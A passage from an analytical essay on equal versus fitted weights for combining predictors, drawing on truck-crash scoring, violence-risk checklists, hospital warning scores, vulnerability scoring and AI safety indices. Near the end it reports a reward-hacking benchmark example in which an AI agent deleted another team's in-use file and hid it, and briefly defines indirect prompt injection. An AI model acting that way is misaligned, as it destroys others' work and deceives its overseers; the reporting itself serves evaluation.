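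*Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"*, a statistician's blog post, raises two objections to the study's design. The first is that the full data sets included the samples used for fitting. This is fair, but the overlap favours regression, so it can't explain why regression lost. The second is that experts chose the signs of the equal weights. Regression had to estimate those signs from data, so whether equal weights had an unfair advantage depends on whether forecasters really know the signs in advance. The post attributes the result to the usual trade-off between two kinds of error, in which equal weights have a fixed error that doesn't vary from sample to sample, while regression is right on average but varies a great deal when data are few and noisy.

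In *Simpler Isn't Better*, a doctoral dissertation at Vanderbilt University, Nelson (2018) partly replicated Dana and Dawes's study. When the simulations used only values that Nelson considers very plausible for social science, equal and correlation weights performed quite differently from how Dana and Dawes had described. Nelson gives nearly the opposite advice, which is to keep using ordinary regression except in the very rare case where the researcher has strong prior knowledge of how the model's parameters are related.

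Both conclusions can follow from the same mathematics. Browne's formula gives these break-even sample sizes for ten predictors:

| Correlation of equal weights with the best weights (ρ) | Best weights explain 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 27 | 47 | 150 |
| 0.90 | 49 | 99 | 350 |
| 0.95 | 94 | 200 | 750 |
| 0.98 | 230 | 520 | 1,970 |

The threshold of 100 cases per predictor, or 1,000 cases here, is about right if ρ is 0.98 and the best weights explain 18% of the variance. If ρ is 0.80 and the best weights explain half of the variance, three cases per predictor are enough. So the disagreement is about which part of the table real problems fall in. We can't settle this by simulation, because whoever writes the simulation chooses the true weights.

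For a given sample size, error variance and predictability, *A Geometric Analysis of When Fixed Weighting Schemes Will Outperform Ordinary Least Squares* (Davis-Stober, 2011) finds the region of true weights in which a fixed set of weights has a smaller expected squared error than regression. It also puts bounds on the share of possible weights in that region. This share would be the probability that the fixed weights do better only if all possible true weights were equally likely. But forecasters pick their predictors for a reason, which tends to make the true weights positive and perhaps more alike.

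Even the effect of correlation among predictors depends on what a simulation holds constant. In the master's thesis *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Ordinary Least Squares Versus Equal Weights*, Ayres (2020) varied the predictors' correlations with the outcome and with each other in samples of 150 and 200. As expected, regression did better relative to equal weights when the predictors' correlations with the outcome differed more. It also seemed to do better when the predictors were more correlated with each other, which appears to contradict Wilks's result that correlated predictors make weights matter less.

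This is because Wilks's result takes the weights as given, while Ayres held each predictor's correlation with the outcome fixed. Suppose two tests correlate with the failure rate at 0.5 and 0.3. If the tests are uncorrelated with each other, those numbers are the best weights, and ρ is 0.97. If they correlate at 0.5, the second test adds little to the first, so the best weights become 0.47 and 0.07 and ρ falls to 0.92. A developer can tell which case applies by checking how the tests correlate with each other and with the failure rate.

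The earlier simulations that Ayres reviews vary just as much. Frank Schmidt found in 1971 that regression needed about 200 cases to do better than equal weights, and Dorans and Drasgow found in 1978 that it needed about 120 to do as well. John Claudy reported in 1972 that with 20 cases, equal weights did best in 16 of 18 artificial populations. Where the predictors had similar correlations with the outcome and low to moderate correlations with each other, equal weights did best at every sample size tested. Claudy also found that the validity of regression weights varied much more from one small sample to the next. A developer has only one set of records to fit its weights to, so it may do considerably worse than the average that Browne's formula gives.

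### Between equal and fitted weights

A forecaster can combine the two methods by starting with equal weights and adjusting them only as far as the data justify.

Ridge regression is the most familiar method of this type. It minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, where the analyst chooses λ. If λ is zero, the result is ordinary regression. As λ increases, the weights shrink towards zero, which makes them less sensitive to chance patterns.

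If the predictors are uncorrelated, ridge regression shrinks every weight by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of models unchanged. If they are correlated, the ratios between the weights also change, and for very large λ they approach the ratios of the predictors' own correlations with the outcome. With enough data to know those correlations, the weights in the three-test example would move from 5:3:1 towards 7:6:5. The 7:6:5 weights have a validity of 0.75, compared with 0.76 for the best weights and 0.73 for equal weights. Ridge regression therefore makes the weights more equal in this example, but it doesn't do so in general.

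A forecaster who wants to start from equal weights can instead penalise each weight's distance from a common value. The Bayesian version treats equal weights as a prior belief and revises that belief using the data. Laughlin (1979) works this out for the standard regression model in *A Bayesian Alternative to Least Squares and Equal Weighting Coefficients in Regression*, and also notes that Wainer, who had firmly recommended equal weights in 1976, tempered that view two years later.

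For one weight, leaving aside how its error correlates with the errors in the others, the revised estimate is

common weight + B × (fitted weight − common weight)

where B = τ²/(τ² + standard error²) and τ is how far the forecaster expects true weights to lie from the common one. Suppose the common weight is 0.3, τ is 0.1 and regression gives a test a weight of 0.6. If the standard error is 0.3, as it might be with a dozen earlier models, B is 0.1 and the revised weight is 0.33. If more records bring the standard error down to 0.05, B is 0.8 and the weight becomes 0.54. The weights start nearly equal and separate as evidence comes in.

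This approach requires a value for τ, just as ridge regression requires one for λ. With many cases, the analyst can try several values and keep the one that best predicts cases left out of the fitting. With only thirteen, the value that predicts best depends heavily on chance, so it is probably better to set τ by judgement before looking at the outcomes. Setting τ to zero gives equal weights and setting it very high gives ordinary regression, so both methods correspond to extreme beliefs about how much tests differ. A moderate belief is usually easier to defend. If a test has the wrong sign in the composite, though, a moderate τ won't correct it unless there are enough data to overturn the prior.

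Using fewer predictors also reduces the data needed. In a study Dawes cites, loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were correct about 74% of the time, and linear models in other studies of the task were correct about 78% of the time on new cases. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80% of the 60 firms correctly. It needed no weights, but if Dawes picked it after seeing how the ratios performed, his choice depended partly on chance.

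### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists ran into the same problem when they began averaging forecasts from several models, such as predictions of next year's output. James Stock and Mark Watson compared weighting schemes in 2004 and found that the best ones often adapted little or not at all to the data, although in theory more accurate forecasts should get more weight. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) uses the term *forecast combination puzzle* for the finding that "optimally" estimated weights often do worse than equal ones.

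Even the best weights often improve little on equal weights. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.2. The best weights are 0.55 and 0.45, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.545, compared with 0.550 for a plain average. A few dozen observations are too few to estimate the weights accurately enough to capture that difference. If all forecasts have the same error variance and every pair has the same correlation, the plain average is optimal. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, derives a broader condition of this kind that also covers forecasts stated as probability distributions.

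*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of this research, attributes the puzzle to the combination of small possible gains and large estimation error. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) gives another cause, which is that when the economy changes abruptly, weights that were best before may be bad afterwards. A plain average suffers less because its weights weren't fitted to the old pattern.

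A more recent explanation is that the tests used to compare forecasts are partly at fault. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) shows that, because of the way forecasters usually produce combinations, standard tests for a difference in accuracy can have low power, meaning that they often miss a real advantage. The tests can also have a false-alarm rate different from the one the analyst set. Both problems favour the plain average, because analysts keep it unless a test shows that another method is better. The paper finds that more efficient estimation methods avoid the loss of power where they are feasible, and demonstrates this on daily financial returns. If this is right, some studies reported that equal weights do as well as fitted ones only because their tests were too weak to detect a difference.

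The puzzle carries over to AI evaluations only in part. Forecasts of output all estimate the same quantity in the same units, so we would expect their best weights to be positive and similar. A jailbreak test and a bias test measure different things, and nobody designed either one to forecast the failure rate, so there is less reason to expect their best weights to be nearly equal. Estimating those weights from data still introduces error, as it does with forecasts of output.

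### When failures are rare

So far, a case has meant one observation with a measured outcome, such as a student's grade. Many deployment failures are yes-or-no events that happen once in thousands of conversations, so even a huge data set may contain very little information about the weights.

Suppose a developer scores each conversation on several warning signs and wants to weight them to predict which conversations end in a failure. It has to learn how failures differ from ordinary conversations. For a standardised warning sign, the variance of the estimated difference in averages is roughly

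1/(number of failures) + 1/(number of other conversations)

With 20 failures and 20 ordinary conversations, the standard error is 0.32. With 20 failures and 100,000 ordinary conversations, it is 0.22, and adding a million more ordinary conversations would barely change it. The average for ordinary conversations is already almost exact at 100,000, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 20 failures.

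Browne's formula leads to the same conclusion. For a rare yes-or-no outcome, s is approximately the number of failures multiplied by D², whatever the total number of conversations. D is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average failure and the average ordinary conversation on the best composite. With ten warning signs as predictors and a ρ of 0.95, regression predicts as well as equal weights when s is about 82. If D is 1, that takes about 82 failures, or eight per predictor. At one failure per 10,000 conversations, the developer would have to examine about 820,000 conversations. If D is 0.5, regression needs about 330 failures. These figures are rough because the formula assumes bell-shaped data, but they are in line with the old rule of thumb in medical statistics of ten events per predictor. Like Dawes's rule, this rule of thumb ignores how strongly the predictors are related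 to the outcome.

A jailbreak test gives each model a single score, which is the same for every conversation with that model, so a million conversations with each of thirteen models still give only thirteen cases for fitting the weights. More conversations make each model's measured failure rate more precise, but that precision is limited by the number of failures. If each model fails about ten times in the sample, chance alone makes the counts vary by around 32%. If the models' true failure rates vary by 30%, more than half of the variation in the recorded rates is then noise, and the three-test composite's best possible validity drops from 0.76 to 0.52. Regression would then need about 74 models to match equal weights, up from 24. With a hundred failures per model, it would need 29.

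## Weights for predicting truck crashes, violence, patient collapse and software attacks

An AI developer may have only a dozen earlier models to learn from, while the US truck regulator has records on hundreds of thousands of companies and more than 100,000 crashes. If weights fitted to past failures are useful anywhere, they should be useful there. There are also good records of rare failures in hospitals, forensic psychiatry and computer security, and researchers in all three fields have compared simple scores with more elaborate ones.

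### How the truck weights were made

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) oversees more than 500,000 companies that run trucks and buses, which it calls carriers. It investigates about 20,000 a year and wants to pick the ones most likely to crash. Its predictors come from about 3.5 million roadside inspections a year, which cover some 900 kinds of violation, from speeding to broken headlamps. The main outcome being predicted is a carrier's later crashes per 100 vehicles.

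Until 2010 the agency used a system called SafeStat, which counted fewer than a fifth of violations and weighted them equally within each of three groups. Its replacement, the Safety Measurement System, counts every safety-related violation and gives each a weight from 1 (such as illegal parking) to 10 (such as reckless driving). The system multiplies this weight by another for how recent the violation is, then adds up the results in each of six categories, such as Unsafe Driving and Vehicle Maintenance. It divides each total by the carrier's number of inspections or vehicles and ranks the carrier against others with a similar amount of data. A seventh category ranks carriers by their past crashes. The agency may send a warning letter to any carrier above the cut-off in a category, or investigate it.

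FMCSA's *Carrier Safety Measurement System (CSMS) Violation Severity Weights* (2009) describes how the weights were derived. Experts sorted roughly 2,000 violations into the six categories and grouped similar ones so that rarely cited violations could share a weight with common ones. Analysts then collected the 2002 to 2007 histories of individual drivers with at least seven or ten inspections. For each category, they regressed a driver's crashes on the driver's rate of violations in each group, using negative binomial regression, a method for small counts that vary more than a simple chance process would produce. They converted each coefficient into a ratio, the factor by which expected crashes rise when the violation rate goes up by one. In each category, the group with the lowest ratio got a weight of 1, the group with the highest got 10, and the rest were scaled proportionally in between.

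That last step can move the weights far from the regression's. If the ratios in one category ran from 1.2 to 1.6, the coefficients, which are the logarithms of these ratios, would run from 0.18 to 0.47. The regression would then weight the top group 2.6 times as heavily as the bottom one. The scale would weight it ten times as heavily, so equal weights would be closer to the regression's than the scale's are.

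The analysts next raised the weights of violations that make crashes worse rather than more frequent, so the weights reflected the severity of crashes as well as their likelihood. Safety investigators and other experts then adjusted the results to account for what the data had missed, so the final weights came partly from tuning and partly from expert judgment.

Before the experts made their changes, the analysts tested several versions. They scored carriers on data from December 2003 to December 2005 and checked how steeply crash rates over the next 18 months rose with the score. But the driver histories used to fit the weights ran to June 2007, so they included the same 18 months and presumably many of the same crashes. The analysts also used the test results to guide the earlier steps. For both reasons, the test was not a proper trial on new cases, though it could show that the weights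 fitted the records.

### What the reviewers found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, rebuilt the system to see how well it worked. GAO's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014) used violations by about 315,000 carriers from December 2007 to December 2009 to predict crashes in the following 18 months, of which there were about 120,000. Most of the weights could not be checked, because 593 of the 754 regulations had each been broken by fewer than 1% of carriers. GAO tested the remaining 160 or so in 24 regression models, and only speeding and failing to wear a seat belt predicted crashes reliably in all of them. Only 13 violations did so in at least half of the models.

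GAO also compared models with and without the violations. A model using only whether a carrier had crashed before, its size and the kind of trucks it ran had an area under the curve of 0.75. This means that, given a random carrier that later crashed and a random one that didn't, the model rates the first as riskier 75% of the time. Adding all the usable violation rates, each with its own fitted weight, raised the figure to 0.77. Among carriers with more than 20 vehicles, it rose from 0.80 to 0.82. Even these small gains may be overstated, because GAO refitted the models on its validation sample instead of carrying the weights over. If the best-fitting weights add so little, other weightings of the same violations are unlikely to add much more.

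Carrier size accounts for much of these models' predictive power, because a company with more trucks has more chances to crash. Size matters less when the outcome is crashes per vehicle. Across all carriers, the model without violations explained 23% of the variation in crash rates, and it still explained 23% after the recorded violation rates were added. The figure rose to 29% when GAO used violation rates that were adjusted towards the average for carriers with little data.

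Part of the trouble is that the predictors are so noisy. About two-thirds of carriers run fewer than four vehicles, and inspectors rarely see them. GAO points out that one extra violation can raise the violation rate of a carrier with 5 inspections twenty times as much as that of a carrier with 100. It tried scoring only carriers with at least 20 inspections or 20 vehicles, depending on the category, and compared the ones each method called high risk:

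| | FMCSA's method | GAO's stricter data rule |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers called high risk | 7,201 | 6,007 |
| Share that later crashed | 39% | 67% |
| Their later crashes | 12,624 | 22,961 |
| Crashes per 100 vehicles | 8.38 | 8.25 |

The stricter rule looks much better in the earlier rows, but the last row shows that the carriers it picked were no more dangerous per vehicle, so it mainly found bigger companies. An agency may still want that if each investigation costs about the same and the aim is to prevent as many crashes as possible. Even so, leaving carriers out improved the results more than any weighting GAO found.

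The agency and its critics also disagreed about how well the scores predicted crashes. GAO cites two studies of individual carriers in which scores in single categories in most cases explained between almost nothing and 7% of the variation in crash rates, a correlation of 0.26 at best. FMCSA replied that carriers above the cut-offs for unsafe driving or for breaking the limits on working hours had, as groups, at least three times the crash rate of carriers below every cut-off. Both can be true, since averaging over hundreds of carriers removes most of the noise. The group figures help in deciding where to send investigators, but they are little help in judging whether a particular small company is safe.

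Congress then ordered a review by the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The resulting report, *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017), describes large differences between states in what inspectors write down. Speeding made up 31.7% of driver violations in Indiana and 4.2% in Arizona. Texas inspectors cited faulty windscreen wipers 12.2 times per 100 relevant inspections, compared with 0.19 in North Dakota. A carrier's score therefore depends partly on where its trucks drive. The report also notes that inspectors could record essentially the same fault under codes whose weights differed by a factor of two or more, so the detailed weights themselves added some noise.

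One category, Driver Fitness, which covers matters such as licences and medical certificates, seemed to predict crashes in the wrong direction. Carriers flagged for it had 3.11 crashes per 100 vehicles, below the national average of 3.43. Among for-hire carriers that mostly run tractor-trailers, flagged carriers had more crashes than average, 7.21 per 100 vehicles against 5.20, possibly because this comparison leaves out companies that make many short trips and have few serious crashes. The panel thought the evidence too weak to justify dropping the category. The agency ranks carriers on each category separately, so a wrong sign here would waste investigations but would not distort the other scores the way it would in a single composite.

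The panel broadly defended counting so many violations. A broken lamp may never cause a crash, but a company that ignores broken lamps may also ignore its brakes. The panel proposed replacing the system with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each violation like an exam question and estimates how much that violation reveals about a carrier's attention to safety. The weights would then come mainly from how violations occur together rather than from their relation to crashes.

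### From ten levels to two

FMCSA finished a study of item response theory in 2019 and decided not to use it. FMCSA's *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024) attributes the decision to the model's complexity and its failure to identify the right carriers accurately. The agency simplified its weights instead.

FMCSA's *New Prioritization Methodology* (2022) sorts 973 violations into 116 groups and counts several violations from one group in the same inspection as one. A group gets a weight of 2 if the inspector ordered the vehicle or driver off the road for any of its violations. In the Unsafe Driving category, a group gets a 2 if a violation could disqualify the driver. All other groups get a 1. The agency scored carriers on data from September 2016 to September 2018, then counted their crashes over the next two years.

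| Weighting | Later crashes per 100 vehicles among flagged carriers |
|---|---|
| Each violation counts 1 | 6.71 |
| Each violation group counts 1 | 6.74 |
| Each violation group counts 1 or 2 | 6.95 |
| National average | 5.00 |

FMCSA concluded that giving every violation its own weight "was not as important as noting that the violation occurred". It had also tried weights derived from regression and from item response theory, but its published comparison gives no crash rates for either, or for the old 1-to-10 scale, so readers have to trust the agency that finely tuned weights did no better. Its main result, a rise from 7.08 to 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles among flagged carriers, reflects nine changes made together, including new cut-offs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

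In the table, giving serious violations more weight than ordinary ones worked slightly better than weighting all violations equally. The flagged carriers' crash rate was 3% higher with two levels of weight than with one, and its excess over the national average was 12% larger. Flagged carriers have tens of thousands of crashes, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference, and the agency got consistent results with data from an earlier year. This agrees with Rozeboom's conclusion that rough whole-number weights capture nearly all the benefit of weighting. The two levels are also expert weights, based on existing rules about when to take a truck or driver off the road rather than estimated from crashes.

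These equal weights differ from the ones in the earlier sections because the agency adds up raw violations without standardising them. Common violations vary more between carriers, so they dominate the total. If 40% of carriers commit one violation and 0.5% commit another, standardising would make a single instance of the rare one count about seven times as much as the common one. With hundreds of kinds of rare violation, one unusual citation could put a small company at the top of the ranking. Anyone combining many tests that models almost never fail would face the same problem, and grouping similar tests before standardising them is a sensible way to avoid it.

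When FMCSA asked for comments, several trade groups supported dropping the ten-point scale but worried that two levels would hide the difference between minor and serious violations. The trucking company Roehl Transport wanted a weight of zero for paperwork violations that don't contribute to crashes, which would remove them as predictors. The agency replied that badly run carriers have many violations of every kind, so the count is informative. In November 2024 it announced that it would adopt the two-level scale.

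### Violent reoffending

Psychiatrists and parole boards often use checklists to judge whether an offender will be violent again. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a well-known Canadian checklist, has tuned weights. Its designers gave a characteristic one point for every five percentage points by which the violent reoffending rate of people who had it differed from the average. Other checklists simply add up the items.

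Martin Grann and Niklas Långström compared tuned weights with equal weights in *Actuarial Assessment of Violence Risk* (2007). They used the ten historical items of the HCR-20 checklist, which include previous violence, substance abuse, employment problems and early maladjustment, to predict later violent crime among about 400 Swedish offenders who had undergone forensic psychiatric assessment. They tried several weighting methods, from simple to statistically elaborate, and none predicted better than the plain sum of the items once they allowed for overfitting. The more complex methods lost more of their apparent accuracy on new cases.

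This is about what one would expect from the mathematics. Even if a third of the offenders had reoffended, the study would have had only about 130 failures for estimating ten weights, which is near the break-even point for moderately good predictors. The items also suit equal weights because researchers had already selected them as risk factors, they all point toward higher risk, and they tend to occur together. The study is good evidence against tuning weights on a few hundred people, but a sample this small could easily miss a modest advantage from tuning that would show up in a national register.

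### Patients who deteriorate

Hospital data are far more plentiful. Nurses regularly record pulse, breathing, blood pressure and other vital signs, and early-warning scores combine these readings into a number that staff use to decide when to call for help. In Britain's National Early Warning Score (NEWS), each of seven measurements gets 0 to 3 points depending on how abnormal it is. NEWS is lightly tuned, because it was developed from an earlier score whose designers adjusted the points by trial and error against hospital records.

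Stuart Jarvis, Caroline Kovacs and colleagues (2015, *Resuscitation*) converted 36 published scores to a binary form in which every abnormal reading counts as 1. They tested how well both forms predicted cardiac arrest, death or an unplanned move to intensive care, using 1.56 million sets of observations from 68,576 hospital stays. The binary form was usually worse than the original at separating patients who had one of these outcomes from those who did not, though for some scores the difference was not statistically significant.

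The binary form of NEWS, however, did better than the full forms of all 35 other scores. Only the full NEWS beat it. Choosing the right measurements and normal ranges apparently mattered more than grading how abnormal each reading was. But grading had some value, because the binary score would have raised 15% more alarms to catch as many emergencies as the full score did at its usual alarm level. A ward has to weigh that extra work against the mistakes nurses make when adding up more complicated points.

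With so many observations, chance had little influence on this result, and the loss from simplifying was real but small. The binary form gives the seven measurements equal weight, but it also removes the difference between a slightly fast pulse and a dangerously fast one. Some of the 15% must come from losing that detail, which has nothing to do with how much the pulse should count relative to blood pressure.

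### Software attacks

The strongest candidate for a case where tuned weights beat equal weights comes from computer security. Organisations learn of tens of thousands of new software vulnerabilities every year and can't fix them all at once, but attackers use only a small share. Many organisations have relied on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each vulnerability from 0 to 10. An analyst answers questions such as whether an attack can come over the internet, whether it needs a password and how much damage it could do. A formula then combines the answers using weights chosen by experts.

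The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) learns from attacks that security sensors detected and estimates the probability that somebody will attack a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains both systems and compared them on about 139,000 vulnerabilities, using scores from October 1, 2023, and attacks over the following month. Attackers exploited 3,852 of them, or 2.8%.

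| Rule for what to fix | Share of all vulnerabilities to fix | Share of those that came under attack | Share of attacked vulnerabilities caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 57.4% | 4.0% | 82.2% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 65.2% | 63.2% |

The CVSS rule caught more of the attacked vulnerabilities than EPSS did, but only by marking more than half of all vulnerabilities for repair. The vulnerabilities it chose were 1.4 times as likely as average to be attacked, compared with about 24 times for those chosen by EPSS. This is by far the widest gap of any comparison in this section.

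Better weights can explain only part of EPSS's advantage over CVSS. The results are for the third version of EPSS, which Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues describe in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023). It uses 1,477 predictors, including whether somebody has published working attack code, while CVSS scores contain far less information. EPSS also combines its predictors with decision trees, so a predictor can matter in one situation and not in another, and the model has no single set of weights. The first version, a logistic regression with 16 variables, was closer to the models discussed here. The third version performed 82% better than the second on the paper's main measure, although the form of the model was much the same, which suggests that better data accounted for much of the progress.

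The two systems also have different aims. The CVSS rating is meant to describe how severe a vulnerability is, and attackers may ignore a severe one if few people use the software. Using the rating as a forecast treats severity weights as predictive weights. It would be fairer to compare EPSS with an equal-weight sum of about ten of its best predictors, scored on later attacks. If that sum predicted attacks nearly as well, the advantage of EPSS would lie in knowing which facts to collect. FIRST released a fourth version of EPSS in March 2025, but the same objection applies to comparing any version with CVSS.

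### Why the results differ

The number of recorded failures best explains the result of the violence study, but it can't explain the truck result. Even if 160 violation types together explained only 5% of the variation in crash rates, and equal weights correlated at 0.95 with the best ones, regression would catch up with equal weights at about 28,000 carriers, less than a tenth of GAO's sample. The weights made little difference because most of the violations were rare, inconsistently recorded or only loosely related to crashes. More data would make the weights more exact without making a violation such as faulty wipers a better predictor of crashes.

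The patient and software cases have better predictors than the truck case. Dangerously low blood pressure is part of the deterioration that doctors are trying to predict, and published attack code gives attackers the means to attack. When predictors are this closely tied to the outcome, a more detailed score can help. It helped hospitals only a little because their simple score used the same good predictors. The security comparison doesn't include a simple score built from the same predictors, so its gap looks much larger.

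How long tuned weights stay useful also depends on how quickly the field changes. The body's response to serious illness changes slowly, so a hospital can use the same points for years. The truck weights came from drivers' records for 2002 to 2007, and the agency was still using the 1-to-10 scale in 2022, when the list of violations had grown from about 650 to 959. Attackers change their methods much faster, but the people who run EPSS publish new scores daily and have rebuilt the model several times. Tuning can work in a changing field if new failures arrive quickly enough for people to keep correcting the weights. AI developers will find this harder because each new model adds only one case and incident records are patchy.

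## How AI safety scores are combined today

The organisations that publish combined safety scores for AI mostly take plain averages and have not tried to fit their weights to failures. This resembles the equal weighting that Dawes recommended, but they don't standardise the scores first, so some tests count several times as much as others.

### Four composites

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades nine AI companies from A to F on their safety practices. The Risk Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, ranks models by their average score on six tests. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and does not combine their scores, although its benchmark for reward hacking (AI agents cheating to complete a task) is itself an average. EuroSafeAI's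 *Research Output* gives preliminary scores for 17 models on criteria such as respect for human rights and historical accuracy.

| Composite | What goes in | How the parts are combined | Who set the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | 37 indicators in six domains | Reviewers grade each domain, and the overall score is the plain average of the six | The institute between domains, seven reviewers within them |
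| Risk Index | Tests of dangerous biology answers, jailbreaks, overconfidence, lying under pressure, and deception and harmful acts in text games | Plain average from 0 to 100, where lower is safer | Center for AI Safety |
| Reward hacking | Share of runs in which an agent cheated, in 25 scenarios | Plain average | Gray Swan |
| EuroSafeAI score | Three component scores out of 100 | Plain average | EuroSafeAI |

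None of the four includes a standardising step, and none has a weight that anyone fitted to failures in use.

The AI Safety Index gives each of its six domains equal weight, but the number of indicators in a domain varies, from four in Governance and Accountability to ten in Information Sharing. If a reviewer treats all indicators in a domain alike, each governance indicator counts two and a half times as much as each one on information sharing. Four of the nine Current Harms indicators are results on safety benchmarks, including those of the Center for AI Safety. On the same assumption, these four make up about 7% of the overall score. Most of the rest of the score concerns company policies, disclosures and research. This weighting is reasonable for judging how responsibly a company behaves, but someone forecasting how often its models will fail would probably want to give the benchmarks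 more weight.

The Future of Life Institute lets the reviewers emphasise whichever indicators they think most important, so they use informal judgement to turn 37 indicators into six grades. Informal judgement did no better than a formula in nearly all the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed. Averaging the reviewers' grades removes some of the inconsistency, but not any bias they share.

One of the indicators also covers publicly reported incidents and how the company responded to them. A company's past record may well help predict its future one, and the no-change baseline also uses the past record to make its predictions. But anyone testing the index against incidents would have to exclude any that the reviewers had already seen.

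Gray Swan does not combine its 17 benchmarks into one score, so readers have to form their own overall impression. Combining them would be hard at present because not every model has been tested on every benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Google's Gemini 4 Neon has eight, so a plain average of each model's available results would compare the two partly on different tests.

### Nominal and effective weights

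A test's *nominal weight* is the number the composite's maker assigns to it. Its *effective weight* is the share of the variation in total scores that comes from that test. This equals the nominal weight times the covariance between the test's scores and the total, divided by the variance of the total. The effective weights of all the tests add up to 1.

EuroSafeAI gives each of its three components a nominal weight of a third, but they contribute unequally to the differences in overall score among its top five models. The first component runs from 57 to 74, the second is 100 for all five models, and the third runs from 64 to 68. The first therefore accounts for 85% of the variation in the overall scores, the third for 15% and the second for none.

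Standardising would even out the first and third components, but it can't be applied to the second because these five models have a standard deviation of zero on it. Tests with very little spread are more of a danger, and there are probably many of them, since models do well on safety tests under normal conditions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Such a test hardly affects a raw average, but standardising it would give chance failures too much influence, as with rare violations in the truck scores.

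The differences in the AI Safety Index are less extreme. The institute publishes domain results only as letters. It converts these to numbers on the American scale, where a B is worth 3.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0. It rounds overall grades down, so xAI's score of 0.65 is an F, just short of the 0.7 needed for a D−. The approximate figures below use the lowest value for each domain's letter grade.

| Domain | Standard deviation across nine companies | Nominal weight | Effective weight |
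|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and Accountability | 1.04 | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Risk Assessment | 1.01 | 16.7% | 18.9% |
| Information Sharing | 0.95 | 16.7% | 18.5% |
| Safety Frameworks | 0.93 | 16.7% | 17.5% |
| Current Harms | 0.90 | 16.7% | 14.6% |
| Existential Safety | 0.57 | 16.7% | 10.7% |

Existential Safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems at least as capable as humans, has about half the effective weight of Governance. The institute calls planning for such risks a pressing need, but its reviewers gave six of the nine companies an F in this domain, so it does little to separate one company from another.

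How a test is scored can also change its effective weight. Gray Swan measures safeguards against chemical misuse by the chance that a jailbreak works in a single attempt, which is 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If it allowed 15 attempts, each with the same independent chance of success, the rates would be about 59% and 19%, and the gap between the models would be nine times as wide. Chemical misuse would then count for far more in a raw average with other tests, even though the models and their safeguards had not changed.

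### A second weighting of the same grades

The Future of Life Institute describes its Current Harms domain as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes." Someone who wanted to predict failures in use might therefore give that domain half the weight and split the rest evenly among the other five. The new score would then be 0.6 times the published overall score plus 0.4 times the Current Harms score.

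| Company | Published score | Current Harms grade | Reweighted score | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | 2.68 | 1st, no change |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.17 | 2nd, no change |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 2.01 | 3rd, no change |
| Meta | 1.32 | D− | 1.07 | 4th to 6th |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C− | 1.21 | 5th to 4th |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C− | 1.20 | 6th to 5th |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.39 | 7th to 8th |
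| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | 0.56 | 8th to 7th |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.20 | 9th, no change |

Meta falls below both Chinese companies even if its true Current Harms score was at the top of the D− range and theirs were at the bottom of the C− range. The swap between xAI and DeepSeek is less certain, because an F can stand for any score from 0 to just under 0.7.

The published and reweighted scores correlate at 0.97, so the choice between them would make very little difference when predicting failures across all nine companies. But it matters a great deal to a customer choosing between Meta and Z.ai. This supports McClelland's distinction between predicting all cases and choosing one.

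Standardising the six domains, by contrast, does not change the order of the companies after the letter grades are converted to numbers. The uneven effective weights are a flaw in the method, but they are harmless here because scores agree so closely across the domains.

### Do safety scores rise and fall together?

The six domains of the AI Safety Index have an average pairwise correlation of 0.85, again using the letter grades. A company that does well in one domain tends to do well in the others, as if a single general factor lay behind all six. With correlations this high, Rozeboom's formula gives a correlation above 0.99 between equally weighted scores and optimally weighted ones, if the best weights are spread evenly between zero and some maximum.

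The index may still fail to predict failures, because the general factor could be openness. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and acknowledges that it is hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. A secretive company would then get low grades in every area. Reviewers might also give low grades in every area to a company they had a poor opinion of overall. If the general factor is openness, and openness has little to do with failures, the index will predict them poorly whatever the weights.

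Current Harms correlates less with the other five domains (0.72 on average) than those five correlate with one another (0.92 on average). Nine companies are too few for precise estimates, but the pattern makes sense because Current Harms is the domain closest to what models actually do. Its lower correlation with the other domains also explains why changing its weight reorders the companies.

Tests of behaviour agree less consistently. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example of what Gray Swan counts as cheating, in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, while Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. But the newest Gemini models were among the most resistant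 to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A buyer who cares about both problems has to decide how much weight to give each.

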